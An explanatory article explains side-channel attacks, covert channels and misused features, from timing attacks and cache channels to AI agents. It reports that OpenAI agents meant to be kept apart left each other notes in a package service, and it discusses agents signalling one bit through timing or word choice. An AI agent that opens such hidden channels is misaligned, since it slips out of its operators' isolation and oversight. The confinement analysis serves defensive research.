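# Side-channel attacks and what the term means for AI agents

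## What side channels, covert channels and misused features are

A side-channel attack is a way of learning a secret from something a computer gives off while it works, such as how long it takes to answer, how much power it draws or how large its messages are. The attacker does not have to break the mathematics of the encryption, and nobody inside the system helps. Cryptographers have studied these attacks since the 1990s and mostly agree on what the term covers. Elsewhere, people use "side channel" more loosely for almost any route around the official one.

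In 2026 the loose use turned up in writing about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. The agents OpenAI was testing, for instance, had a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Such agents usually work inside a sandbox, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its glossary entry *Sandbox* as a restricted environment that keeps software away from system resources it isn't authorized to use. Some of OpenAI's agents, which the company meant to keep apart, left notes for one another in a service for distributing software packages. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents without any tool for working together had, in rare cases during training, "found ways to collaborate via side channels".

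It matters whether AI agents leaving each other notes in a service built for something else counts as a side-channel attack, because the remedies differ. Engineers can deal with a leak by making the by-product uninformative, for example by having every answer take the same amount of time. That does little to stop two programs from signalling to each other on purpose. To prevent that, the operator has to reduce what both programs can reach. A programming error needs a patch, which would fix neither of the other problems.

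### A password check that leaks

Suppose a website protects an account with a password of eight lower-case letters. When someone types a guess, the program compares it with the real password letter by letter, from the left, and stops at the first wrong letter. It makes one comparison if the first letter is wrong, but four if the first three are right and the fourth is wrong, so the refusal arrives very slightly later in the second case.

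Without timing information, an attacker has to guess all eight letters at once, and with 26 choices for each there are 26^8, or 208,827,064,576, possible passwords. An attacker who can time the responses precisely enough can find the letters one at a time. They try up to 26 guesses that differ only in the first letter, keep the one that took longest to fail, and move on to the second letter. The eighth letter needs no timing, because the right one opens the account. This takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. At a thousand guesses a second, the worst case drops from more than six and a half years to about a fifth of a second.

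In practice, one comparison takes only a few billionths of a second, so ordinary network delays can easily hide it. But the attacker can repeat each guess and average the times. Even a thousand tries of every guess is only 208,000 tries, about a millionth of 26^8. Limiting wrong guesses, or always comparing all eight letters before answering, would hinder the attacker far more than network delays do.

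The attacker didn't have to break in, since anyone may type a guess into a login page, and didn't need an accomplice. The program answered every guess correctly, but the time it took to answer leaked the secret. The programmer probably never thought of that time as an output.

### Kocher's timing attacks

The modern field starts with Kocher (1996), *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which showed that an eavesdropper could recover the entire secret key from a vulnerable system just by timing its replies. Diffie-Hellman, RSA and DSS were widely used public-key methods for agreeing on keys, encrypting and signing. Engineers already knew that timing could leak some information, but one might have expected the leak to be minor, such as how many 1s a key contains. The finding seemed urgent enough that Kocher had released a preliminary draft the previous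 December through *Announce* (1995), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, which warned that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk.

The method resembles the password trick but uses statistics on many measurements instead of a single clean one. In Diffie-Hellman, and in the simplest form of RSA, the computer raises a known number y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after division by a public number n, written R = y^x mod n. A simple program works through x one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. How long that multiplication takes depends on y. An attacker who knows the program's design can predict how much time a guessed digit should have taken for each of many recorded messages, and subtract it from the measured total. If a calculation has w steps, the variance of the total time is Var(e) + w·Var(t), where t is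 the time for one step and e the measurement error. Subtracting b correctly guessed steps leaves Var(e) + (w − b)·Var(t). A step predicted from a wrong digit adds a Var(t) instead of removing one. So the attacker keeps whichever guess lowers the variance and uses the same measurements to guess the next digit. The attacker can also detect a mistake, because after a wrong digit the predictions for later digits no longer match the measured times.

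Kocher tested this on a 120-MHz Pentium computer running a standard cryptographic toolkit. One full calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 millionths of a second, so the attack relied on a variation of less than a tenth of a percent. With only 250 timings per trial, the correct guess beat an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%, slightly above the predicted 84%. The attack needed accurate timings and a secret exponent that stayed in use, and the versions against DSS and some faster forms of RSA were still theoretical. Random delays are a weak defence because the attacker can collect more samples. A hundred times more noise means roughly ten thousand times more measurements, which hinders the attacker but is a smaller safety margin than cryptographers want. Kocher preferred "blinding", in which the computer multiplies the incoming message by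 a secret random number before the calculation and corrects for it afterwards, so the attacker doesn't know the calculation's input and has no basis for predicting its timing.

Kocher's phrase in the paper was "timing channels". Security engineers also use that phrase for something different, a program that deliberately varies its timing to send a message. This double meaning is one reason the vocabulary is still muddled.

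### What the official definitions cover

NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry gives nearly identical definitions from three NIST publications. They define it as an attack "enabled by leakage of information from a physical cryptosystem" (one version has "deployed" in place of "physical"), and the usual examples are timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Kocher's attack fits this definition, but the password check fits less well because comparing letters isn't really a cryptosystem.

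NIST's separate entry for *side channel*, from its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is wider. It covers any case in which an attacker infers something about a secret from a program's "non-functional characteristics", such as running time or memory, or from coincidental effects of the hardware. The password check clearly fits this definition. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several public security catalogues, hosts a still wider entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, which concerns attacks against spacecraft. It includes attackers who observe the hardware and also those who disturb it, for instance by using a voltage glitch to make a chip skip a check. That stretches the term a fair way, because glitching a chip changes what it does and timing it doesn't.

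None of these entries includes a sender, which is the main difference from a covert channel. Computer scientists have worried about covert channels at least since Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on programs that leak confidential data. The standard US government definition is in CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, and NIST reproduces it in its *covert channel* entry. Under this definition, a covert channel is an "unintended or unauthorized intra-system channel" over which "two cooperating entities" pass information in a way that "violates the system's security policy but does not exceed ...".

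For example, suppose a payroll program is allowed to read salaries and add jobs to a shared printer queue, and a visitor is allowed to see the queue but not the salaries. If the program encodes salaries in the pattern of its print jobs, the visitor can decode them. Each has done only what they had permission to do, but their actions together violate the rule that visitors can't see salaries.

The committee took its wording from Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. Shirey adds that the two parties can both be insiders, or one can be an outsider with no access rights. Shirey also describes a covert channel as a feature that the system's architects "neither designed nor intended for information transfer". This is stricter than the definition, because it would exclude a path that designers built for passing information but that a particular user has no permission to use. The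 phrase "unintended or unauthorized" covers such a path. The difference is important for notes in a shared service, because people may disagree about whether storing a file for others to fetch is already "information transfer".

There are two standard kinds of covert channel. In a covert timing channel, as Shirey defines it, the sender varies its own use of a resource so that the receiver sees the system respond faster or slower. In a storage channel, according to NIST's *covert storage channel* entry, one party writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another party later reads it. That second definition alone would also cover ordinary shared documents, so it has to be read together with the parent definition of a covert channel, which requires the exchange to violate a policy.

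MITRE's definition of a covert channel is much looser. It appears in *CWE-514* (version of October 2026), an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public list of the kinds of weakness found in software and hardware. The entry defines a covert channel as a path for transferring information "in a way not intended by the system's designers", with no mention of cooperation or access rights. MITRE notes that the system has typically not authorized the transmission, but only when describing consequences. The entry's example is a password check that compares lengths and then letters, stopping at the first mismatch. An attacker who times the check can work out the length and then the password in a few hundred guesses. This is clearly a side channel under NIST's wider entry, but it cannot be a covert channel under the CNSSI wording, which requires two cooperating parties, because nobody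 is deliberately sending the information.

| Definition | What carries the information | Do the two ends cooperate? | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, side-channel attack | Leakage from a cryptosystem | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, side channel | Running time, memory use, hardware effects | Not mentioned; one party is an attacker | Not mentioned |
| NIST, covert channel (CNSSI 4009) | An unintended or unauthorized channel within a system | Yes | Neither end exceeds them |
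| MITRE, CWE-514 | Any path used in a way the designers did not intend | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

It seems best to follow the CNSSI wording, since MITRE's would put Kocher's eavesdropper and the payroll program's accomplice under one name, and they call for different defences. The difference between the two kinds of channel can be small. Blinding works against ordinary hardware, but Kocher conceded that it offers no proof of safety, because someone could maliciously design a device whose running times have sharp spikes that correspond to bits of the key. The attacker would still be measuring running times, but the side channel would have become a covert one because the device would be designed to send the key.

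Access rights distinguish a covert channel from a break-in. Two programs that steal an administrator's password to swap files fall outside the CNSSI definition of a covert channel, however secret the swap. Access rights don't help to tell a side channel from a covert channel, since the person timing the login page has also stayed within their rights.

### Leaks, misused features and exploited flaws

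In the examples so far, information travels through by-products such as time, or through something built for another purpose, such as a printer queue. A feature put to an unexpected use, like the queue, is different from software that is broken.

The clearest treatment is probably *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a NIST report by LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012) on how to rate the severity of vulnerabilities. They define a software flaw as an unintended error in design or coding, such as failing to check user input for malicious characters or excessive length. In feature misuse, the feature works as intended, but the designers made an assumption about trust, often without noticing, and someone violates it. One of their examples is the Address Resolution Protocol, which computers on a local network use to find out which machine has which address. The protocol accepts any reply. That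 was reasonable enough when engineers standardized it, more than 25 years before the report, but an attacker on the same network can send false replies and redirect other people's traffic. Another example is email that displays web formatting, which lets a sender disguise a malicious link as a harmless one.

LeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can be hard to tell apart, and offer a test: removing a flaw loses nothing of value, while removing a misused feature also removes something useful. For example, turning off web formatting in email gets rid of disguised links, but also of the formatting. They also think that misuse is always possible in principle, because every feature relies on some assumption about trust.

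MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns also has an entry for this, *CAPEC-212*, "Functionality Misuse". It covers an adversary who uses a legitimate capability, without altering it, in a way nobody intended. One type it lists is locking people out of their accounts. The entry also includes features with design flaws, and MITRE files attacks on firmware with unpatchable vulnerabilities under the same heading, which blurs the line that LeMay and colleagues drew. In both sources, misuse involves some harm to security, so keeping a shopping list in an unsent email draft would not count, even though the designers may not have intended that use.

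A timing leak differs from an exploited flaw in the sense that matters here, though one could argue that stopping at the first wrong letter is a design flaw, and after 1996 it is hard to excuse in security software. Someone who exploits a flaw gets the system to do something it should have refused, while someone who times the password check learns from up to 207 correct refusals.

An attacker who times a login page's replies to work out a password is exploiting a leak. If the site locks an account after five wrong guesses, someone who enters five wrong guesses to lock a rival out is misusing a feature, because the lock works as its programmers built it. If an enormously long password crashes the check and lets the visitor in, the check has a flaw.

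Suppose an employee knows whether a confidential merger will go ahead, and has agreed on a signal with a friend outside the company. If it will, the employee will lock a certain unused account by typing wrong passwords into it. That evening the friend tries to log in and sees whether the account is locked. This is a misused feature and, by the CNSSI wording, also a covert storage channel. Both terms can apply because "misused feature" describes the carrier, while "covert channel" describes the people at the two ends and the rule they are breaking. Deciding that agents misused a feature therefore doesn't settle whether they had a covert channel, or the other way round.

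### Four questions for every case

One label can't capture all these distinctions, so it is more useful to ask the same four questions about each case. If an incident involves several channels, the questions need separate answers for each one.

1. **Was the carrier built to carry messages?** If so, it is an overt channel. NIST's *overt channel* entry, again from CNSSI 4009, has this as a path "designed for the authorized transfer of data". Company email is an overt channel, and it remains one when an employee emails out something forbidden. The running time of a password check is at the opposite extreme. Shared file stores are somewhere in between, as their designers meant one user to write data and another to read it, though not necessarily as conversation.

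2. **Did the source of the information cooperate?** The source is whatever program or person holds the information, which need not be the owner. In the payroll example the company would be horrified, but the program that reads the salaries is doing the signalling, so the source cooperates. In Kocher's attack it does not.

3. **Whose security policy was crossed?** A security policy is the set of rules about who may learn, send or change what in a system. There is often more than one. The company that runs an agent has rules for it, the owner of a website has rules for visitors, and a user may have expectations that nobody wrote down. A message can break one party's rules and be perfectly fine by another's. If it breaks nobody's, then it isn't a covert channel in the CNSSI sense, however odd it looks.

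4. **Was a flaw exploited?** The test is whether someone got the system to do a thing it should have refused. This needs care when a break-in and a message occur together. An intruder might exploit a programming error to get into a server and then leave a note there for an accomplice in an ordinary text file. The error explains how the intruder got in, but the text file worked as text files always do.

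## A confined program that signals to an accomplice

The first of the six cases is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. For example, a company might use an outside firm's program to work out its taxes. The program, which Lampson called the service, has to read the company's accounts, but the company wants to be sure none of the figures reach the outside firm. Lampson named this the confinement problem.

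Ordinary access controls can stop the service from opening other files, but they can't stop it from leaking the accounts it is allowed to read. A leak is also harder to notice than bad work, because it generally leaves no sign. If the service gets the taxes wrong, the customer has the wrong figures as evidence and can ask for a refund.

### Why blocking files and messages is not enough

Lampson listed seven ways for the service to get data out, and four are fairly obvious. The service could keep the data in memory until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner can read, or send a message through the system's messaging facility. An operator can close these routes by wiping the service's memory between calls, blocking its messages, and denying it write access to any file the owner can read.

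The remaining channel is the bill, which the owner has to see. If the service can choose the last two digits of the amount, each bill can carry one of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

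The file lock is subtler. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. Suppose the service may read a certain file and its owner may write to it. Without changing the file, the service can hold it open or close it, and the owner's program can detect which by trying to write. Each attempt gives the owner one bit. With a few more files to synchronize the two programs, the service can send any number of bits.

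Even if the operator removes every shared file, the two programs still share a machine. The service can switch between heavy calculation and waiting for the disk, and another program running at the same time can observe the change in performance. Other users' work adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero. He credited both this example and the file lock to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

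### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. A storage channel is anything the system stores that the service can change and an unconfined program can read. The file lock is one, because the system must record which files are open. A legitimate channel is one the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. A covert channel is one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

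Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than people do now. He classed the file lock as a storage channel, and therefore not as a covert one, even though nobody designed locks for sending messages. The US Defense Department later widened the term to include storage channels, and current official definitions do the same. Under these definitions, the file lock is a covert storage channel and the load on the machine is a covert timing channel.

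In practice, timing channels differ from storage channels in that the receiver needs a clock. Gligor (1993) acknowledged in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the Defense Department's handbook on the subject, that there is no fundamental distinction in theory, because changing how the two programs synchronize can turn one kind into the other. He kept the distinction only for consistency with the department's earlier standard.

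The modern definition of a covert channel depends on the rules in force. Gligor argued that the idea is irrelevant where users decide for themselves who may see their files, because a dishonest program running on a user's behalf can share the files openly without signaling through file locks or timing.

A covert channel can also carry forbidden information into a program, and that information need not be secret. In one of Gligor's examples, a user who has no authority over payments uses a covert channel to send instructions to an untrusted accounts program that prints cheques. The harm is that the program prints a cheque it shouldn't.

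In Lampson's case, the answers to the four questions are fairly clear. Nobody built the lock or the machine's load to carry messages, though the bill exists to inform the owner. The source cooperates, because the service itself sends the signal. The signaling breaks the customer's policy, and it requires no flaw, since the lock is working properly when it blocks the owner. This makes it a covert channel in the modern sense, not a side-channel attack.

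In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) noted that a few covert channels work without any planted program, typically where the secret is how busy the system is at some level of secrecy. Most people would now call this a side channel, because the outsider learns the secret by watching the load, without a cooperating program inside.

### Lampson's remedies

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program may not call any other program. This would be sufficient but is quite impractical, because a program needs the operating system even to read a file. A more realistic rule lets the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so somebody has to find all its channels and block them one by one. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous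 way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Storage channels seemed easier to block. If the owner tries to write to a file that the service is reading, for instance, the system can give the service a private copy and let the owner go ahead, so the lock no longer reveals anything. For the bill and the load, Lampson proposed that the customer should decide what goes into the channel. The customer can calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. The operating system can hold the load to a pattern the customer specifies, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk activity. Since this may use a lot of computing resources, Lampson also offered a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the channel can carry.

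### The Orange Book's thresholds

The less demanding alternative became the basis of official guidance. The Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, covered computers that held data at several levels of secrecy and served users with different clearances. The worry was that someone with a high clearance might unknowingly run a "Trojan horse", a program with a hidden purpose, which would then signal to a user with a lower clearance.

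The standard assigned systems grades from D up to A1. For class B2, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels, work out the maximum rate of each, and make the system able to record events that might be part of using one. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1 required formal methods. A separate guideline suggested which rates to worry about.

| Maximum rate of the channel | What the guideline advised |
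|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that anyone calls secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Remove or slow it if the cost in performance allows; otherwise audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to audit its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | No action |

The highest limit was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Gligor acknowledged that the two lower limits didn't rest on any specific policy. They were a compromise between security and the cost of closing channels.

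To estimate how fast the two programs can communicate, an analyst counts the different messages they could exchange in a given time. If N(t) is the number of possible messages that take time t, the capacity is C = lim log₂N(t)/t as t grows without limit. For example, if each bit takes a fiftieth of a second, N(t) is 2^(50t) and the capacity is 50 bits per second. The analyst assumes that nobody else is using the machine and that synchronizing the programs takes no time, so the result is an upper limit on the channel's rate.

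Gligor analyzed two storage channels in Secure Xenix, an operating system, on an IBM PS/2 computer. In the first, the receiver learns whether a shared table of file records is full, and the channel can carry up to 47.63 bits per second. In the second, the receiver learns whether a directory is empty, at up to 0.512 bits per second. Under the guideline, the developers should close or slow the first channel if they can, while the second is acceptable if the system can audit it.

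Closing a channel usually means that programs stop sharing something. If each level of secrecy has its own portion of memory, a program can't signal to another level by filling memory, but some portions will sit idle while others run short. Slowing a channel can be less wasteful. Many systems numbered new programs in order, so a gap in the numbers revealed that another program had started a new one. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Random numbering reduces that to almost nothing with negligible overhead. Randomizing the clocks that programs can see hinders timing channels more generally, and on one VAX computer it reduced performance by only 5% to 6%.

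Auditing is the weakest of the three. The steps used to send a covert message are often ones that legitimate programs also take, so the log may not show that anything is wrong or which program is the sender. If the sender encrypts the message first, the log can't reveal what leaked. The Orange Book also required only that a system be capable of auditing these channels, so an operator could leave auditing off.

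### Whether a slow channel is a safe one

One of Gligor's own examples casts doubt on the thresholds. Suppose a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour login session, and has a channel that carries 0.1 bits per second, a rate low enough to cause little concern under the guideline. The channel can leak a key in 64 ÷ 0.1 = 640 seconds, or 10 minutes and 40 seconds, which leaves the accomplice more than seven hours to use it. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for such a system. At that rate, leaking a key takes 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours, so the key expires before the accomplice has all of it.

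A much faster channel may do less harm in another system. Gligor also considered an archive of up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. At 10,000 bits per second, leaking one image takes about three and a half minutes, so an hour's leak would release less than 0.2% of the archive, and an audit would probably catch a longer leak. Gligor judged this threat negligible. That seems right if the images are about equally sensitive, but not if one matters far more than the rest and the sender can pick it out.

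Proctor and Neumann objected to the idea of a safe rate. They argued that low capacity delays a leak without preventing it, and that the answer to one crucial yes-or-no question may be enough to compromise a system. At a millionth of a bit per second, sending that answer takes a million seconds, or almost twelve days. A noisy channel can leak it too. Suppose the receiver gets one reading every 1,000 seconds and each has a 75% chance of being right. After 19 readings, which take a little over five hours, the more frequent answer is right about 99% of the time. Proctor and Neumann accepted slow channels only in special cases, such as battlefield data that stops being secret before it can leak.

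Capacity can also be misleading. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a channel whose first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the capacity is the limit of n/(2^n − 1) as n grows, which is zero. Yet a four-bit message arrives without error in 15 ticks. Capacity describes the average rate for long messages over long periods, so it can miss the leak of a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang therefore wanted designers to consider small messages separately, including how long they are and how accurately they arrive.

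Proctor and Neumann thought that practical systems could avoid covert channels altogether if each processor handled only one level of secrecy and the levels shared only specially designed disks and network units. Moskowitz and Kang thought that many practical systems could never get rid of the channels, because doing so would make the systems unreliable. In their example, a low-secrecy personnel program asks a high-secrecy pay program to read the hours people have worked, and then resets the hours to zero. If the pay program confirms that it has finished, it can signal to the personnel program by delaying the confirmation. Without a confirmation, the personnel program can't tell whether its request arrived, and may erase hours that nobody has paid for. Keeping old copies of the hours helps only until the system has to delete those copies.

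### When the sender can choose what to leak

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, applied this worry to AI agents. Suppose the customer can't inspect the program that writes Lampson's bill and can only check that the amount looks about right. The customer can still put a ceiling on the leak, which is the amount of information each bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ceiling but argues it need not limit the harm if the service and its owner are "strategic", meaning that each can reason about what the other will do and understand.

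If a bank customer's file contains many thousands of bits, limiting a leak to one bit protects nearly all of it, but that bit could reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The two agents may not need to agree beforehand on what the bit means. If they share enough background knowledge, the same damaging question may stand out to both, and the channel then has to carry only the answer. In the extreme case, one bit could be enough for them to settle on the joint action that harms the customer most.

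The argument requires a sender that can pick out the damaging fact, enough common knowledge for the receiver to pick out the same one, and enough capacity to carry the answer. If any of these is missing, the older reasoning still works. But it is very hard to slow a channel so much that it lacks the capacity. A yes-or-no fact with even odds contains one bit, and a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has contains only about 0.08 bits on average. Keeping the total leak below that is close to removing the channel. When the harm is spread over many bits, ordinary limits on capacity can still be enough.

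Schroeder de Witt's contrast with ordinary programs seems overdrawn. He assumes that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than some arbitrary part of the file, but a dishonest owner could write a program that leaks only the credit score. So a limit on leakage didn't guarantee a limit on harm in 1973 either. Schroeder de Witt concedes that earlier researchers had separated leakage from harm, and presents the paper as a new reading of confinement, not a new theory of communication.

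Agents would add the ability to choose the fact after seeing the data, perhaps without anyone having planned a leak. The paper has no experiment of its own on how often two agents would settle on the same fact. Even if they rarely would, the practical advice holds up fairly well. Designers should limit what agents can do with a leaked bit as well as how many bits can leak. For example, if one bit could set off a payment, a cap on payments would help more than a slower channel.

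*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month and written mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes an operating system that narrows the channels available to an agent. The agent must declare beforehand what its task requires, and the system creates only the matching functions. An agent that hasn't declared a need for the network has no network function to call, and even one that has can't open a raw connection. This is much stricter than the sandboxes that most agents work in, but it is a conceptual design, with no measurements of how much would still leak.

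Zhao and colleagues nonetheless state that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated". An agent could still signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its output, or whether it makes a certain request. To limit this, they propose sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to standard sizes, which is close to what Lampson suggested for the load on the machine. They aim to leave only slow channels that an operator can model and monitor. But even a slow channel can leak a short secret, which is also the objection to the Orange Book's thresholds.

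Word choice is probably the hardest channel to narrow. An agent that can pick between two equally good summaries of a document can send one bit through its choice, and an agent with 1,024 acceptable versions can send ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest fixed templates for highly sensitive work. Templates remove most of the choice, but they also remove much of the reason to have a language model write the summary.

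## A shared processor cache that serves both purposes

Lampson's programs could signal through the load on a shared machine. Two programs can signal in a similar way, but far faster, through a shared processor cache. The cache can also leak a secret from a program not designed to signal.

### How sharing a cache affects timing

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. Main memory holds far more but takes longer to reach, so a program gets its data sooner if the cache has a copy. When the cache is full, new data pushes out old data. If two programs share a cache, one can push out the other's data, and the other then waits longer the next time it needs that data.

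A program whose own reads have slowed down can detect that the other program has used the cache, and roughly which part, but neither can read the other's data this way.

In *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (2005), Colin Percival studied this on an Intel Pentium 4 with Hyper-Threading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. The two programs shared an 8-kilobyte cache and a slower 512-kilobyte one. When data was missing from the smaller cache, fetching it from the larger one took about 30 extra clock cycles, or roughly 11 billionths of a second. VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, says the paper arguably introduced practical cache side channels, though Percival noted that caches had already exposed some encryption software to timing attacks.

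### One receiver, two kinds of source

Percival started with two cooperating programs, a "Trojan" that sends data and a "Spy" that receives it. The Trojan pushed some of the Spy's data out of the smaller cache, and the Spy detected the resulting delays. They could send 32 bits in about 5,000 clock cycles, or nearly 18 million bits per second at 2.8 billion cycles per second, but up to a quarter of the bits arrived wrong.

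Correcting errors uses some of that rate. If each bit has a probability p of being wrong, the share left for the message is at most 1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.25 this is about 0.19, which leaves roughly 3.4 million bits per second. Percival estimated the channel's capacity at 400 kilobytes per second, or 3.2 million bits. That is 32,000 times the rate that counts as too fast for a secure system under the Orange Book's guideline. The larger cache could carry about 100 kilobytes per second. Even if the programs took turns on the processor, it could carry a few thousand bits per second on a quiet machine, because some data stays in the cache from one turn to the next.

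Percival then kept the Spy but replaced the Trojan with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which was signing a message with a 1,024-bit RSA key. Unlike the Trojan, OpenSSL was not designed to send information to the Spy. As in Kocher's attack, the calculation was a series of squarings and multiplications whose order depended on a secret exponent. The two operations used different working memory, so they left different traces in the cache.

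OpenSSL split the work into two calculations, each with a 512-bit exponent. The order of the operations typically revealed about 200 bits of each exponent. Traces of the stored multipliers revealed another 110 bits on average, for a total of about 310 out of 512.

The other 202 bits have too many possible combinations to guess, but the attacker can work them out using the public part of the RSA key, N. N is the product of two secret prime numbers, and the exponents depend on those primes. Someone who knows more than half the bits of both exponents can use N to rule out wrong combinations before there are too many to check. They can then recover the primes, and from those the whole key.

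Kocher's attacker needed timings from many messages, while Percival's needed to observe only one signing operation but had to run a program on the victim's processor. Percival made the test easier by starting the Spy first and running few other programs, and conceded that an attacker without those advantages might need several attempts.

By the CNSSI wording, the Trojan and the Spy used a covert channel because they cooperated, while the theft of OpenSSL's key was a side-channel attack. Percival used the terms in the same way. Both experiments used the same hardware and receiving program, so neither of these determines which term applies.

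The two uses also differ in what can leak. A Trojan can send anything it can read, and at Percival's rate a 1,024-bit number would take about a third of a millisecond. OpenSSL leaked only information that affected its memory use, and the attacker had to work out the rest.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, covered both uses in a single vulnerability note. The cache may not have had a flaw in the sense used so far, since the Spy only read its own data, which the system was right to allow. But Percival thought processor designers could easily have blocked both channels, so the cache could arguably be said to have a design flaw.

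### Which remedies stop which use

Percival suggested changes to processors, operating systems and encryption software. They don't all work against both uses.

| Remedy | Effect on the theft of a key | Effect on two cooperating programs |
|---|---|---|
| Give each program its own part of the cache | Stops it | Stops them |
| Let a program push out another's data only if the other has more than its fair share of the cache | Leaves too little to matter | Almost removes the channel |
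| Never run two programs on one core at the same time | Stops the attack Percival tested | Leaves a slower channel when programs take turns |
| Write encryption software whose steps and memory use don't depend on the key | Stops it | None |

Rewriting the encryption software stops the theft of the key because the traces in the cache no longer reveal anything about it. Percival estimated that this could slow RSA by as little as 10%, but the rewriting would be a lot of work. OpenSSL's code for handling large numbers alone contained more than a thousand "if" statements, any of which might make the program behave differently for different keys. Because many programs used many different encryption libraries, Percival wanted operating systems to deal with the problem first.

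None of that rewriting would hinder a Trojan, which can use the cache however its author likes.

The traditional remedy for timing channels is to deny programs access to the clock, which in principle works against both uses of the cache. Percival pointed out that this fails on machines with several processors, where a program can make a good enough clock of its own. Many ordinary programs also need access to the real clock.

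### Strangers on the same rented computer

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's processor, which was a serious limitation when companies mostly used their own computers. Cloud providers changed that by renting out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, but several may run on one physical server. Software called a hypervisor isolates the virtual machines from each other, but they can still share a processor and its caches.

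Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, asked whether one customer of Amazon's cloud service could use a shared cache to spy on another. They assumed that Amazon was honest and that the attacker was an ordinary paying customer. The attacker first has to get a virtual machine onto the same server as the target's, and then learn something about the target.

In some realistic scenarios, an attacker who spent a few dollars on virtual machines had a 40% chance of getting one onto the target's server. The smallest machine cost ten cents an hour, and an account could normally run 20 at once. The attacker could narrow the search using Amazon's internal network addresses, which indicated a target's approximate location and its machine type.

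The evidence that an attacker could then learn a secret was weaker. Ristenpart and colleagues called their side-channel results preliminary. They could measure how heavily other machines were using the cache and when bursts of activity occurred, which might reveal the timing of someone's keystrokes. They knew of no published work that had extended Percival's kind of key theft to virtual machines, and they expected significant practical difficulties. Within a few years, though, other researchers extracted a decryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine in a laboratory.

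Ristenpart and colleagues thought the best solution was for providers to be open about the risk and give customers some control over where their virtual machines run. A customer who has a server to themselves avoids the risk from other customers, but cloud computing is cheap in large part because customers share servers.

Two virtual machines can also deliberately signal to each other through the cache. Public clouds generally let customers send each other data, so this is a covert channel in the CNSSI sense only if some other policy forbids the exchange, such as a bank's ban on communication between its payroll machine and any machine outside the bank.

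The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) described a covert channel that overcame the noise of a busy cloud server by handling errors and scheduling the communication between the two machines. Getting both machines onto one server was still not trivial. The headline's "steal" is a little misleading, because the method needs a program at each end. A side-channel attacker timing an unwitting victim can repeat the measurement if the victim repeats the calculation, but can't get the victim to add error correction. Noise is therefore probably a better defence against side-channel attacks than against covert channels.

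### Spectre

Spectre, which researchers including Kocher made public in 2018, combined the two ideas by making an innocent program act as the sender. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched can leave a trace in the cache. A Spectre attacker provokes a wrong guess that makes the victim's program briefly handle a secret it would normally leave alone, in a way that affects the cache. 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how attacks using Spectre and a related vulnerability, Meltdown, infer data from these traces that the attacker has no right to read. This is still a side-channel attack, since the victim isn't cooperating, but the attacker can influence what leaks, which Percival's could not. Hardware and software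 makers have since restricted risky guesses, and browser makers have made the clocks available to websites less precise. Operators can also divide a cache between programs. But VUSec showed with its TLBleed attack that another shared part of the processor, which stores recently used memory addresses, could leak secrets too, and considered that part practically impossible to divide. In response, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD decided to turn off Hyper-Threading by default, whereas in 2005 they had only suggested that affected users turn it off themselves.

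### OpenAI's test with cooperating agents

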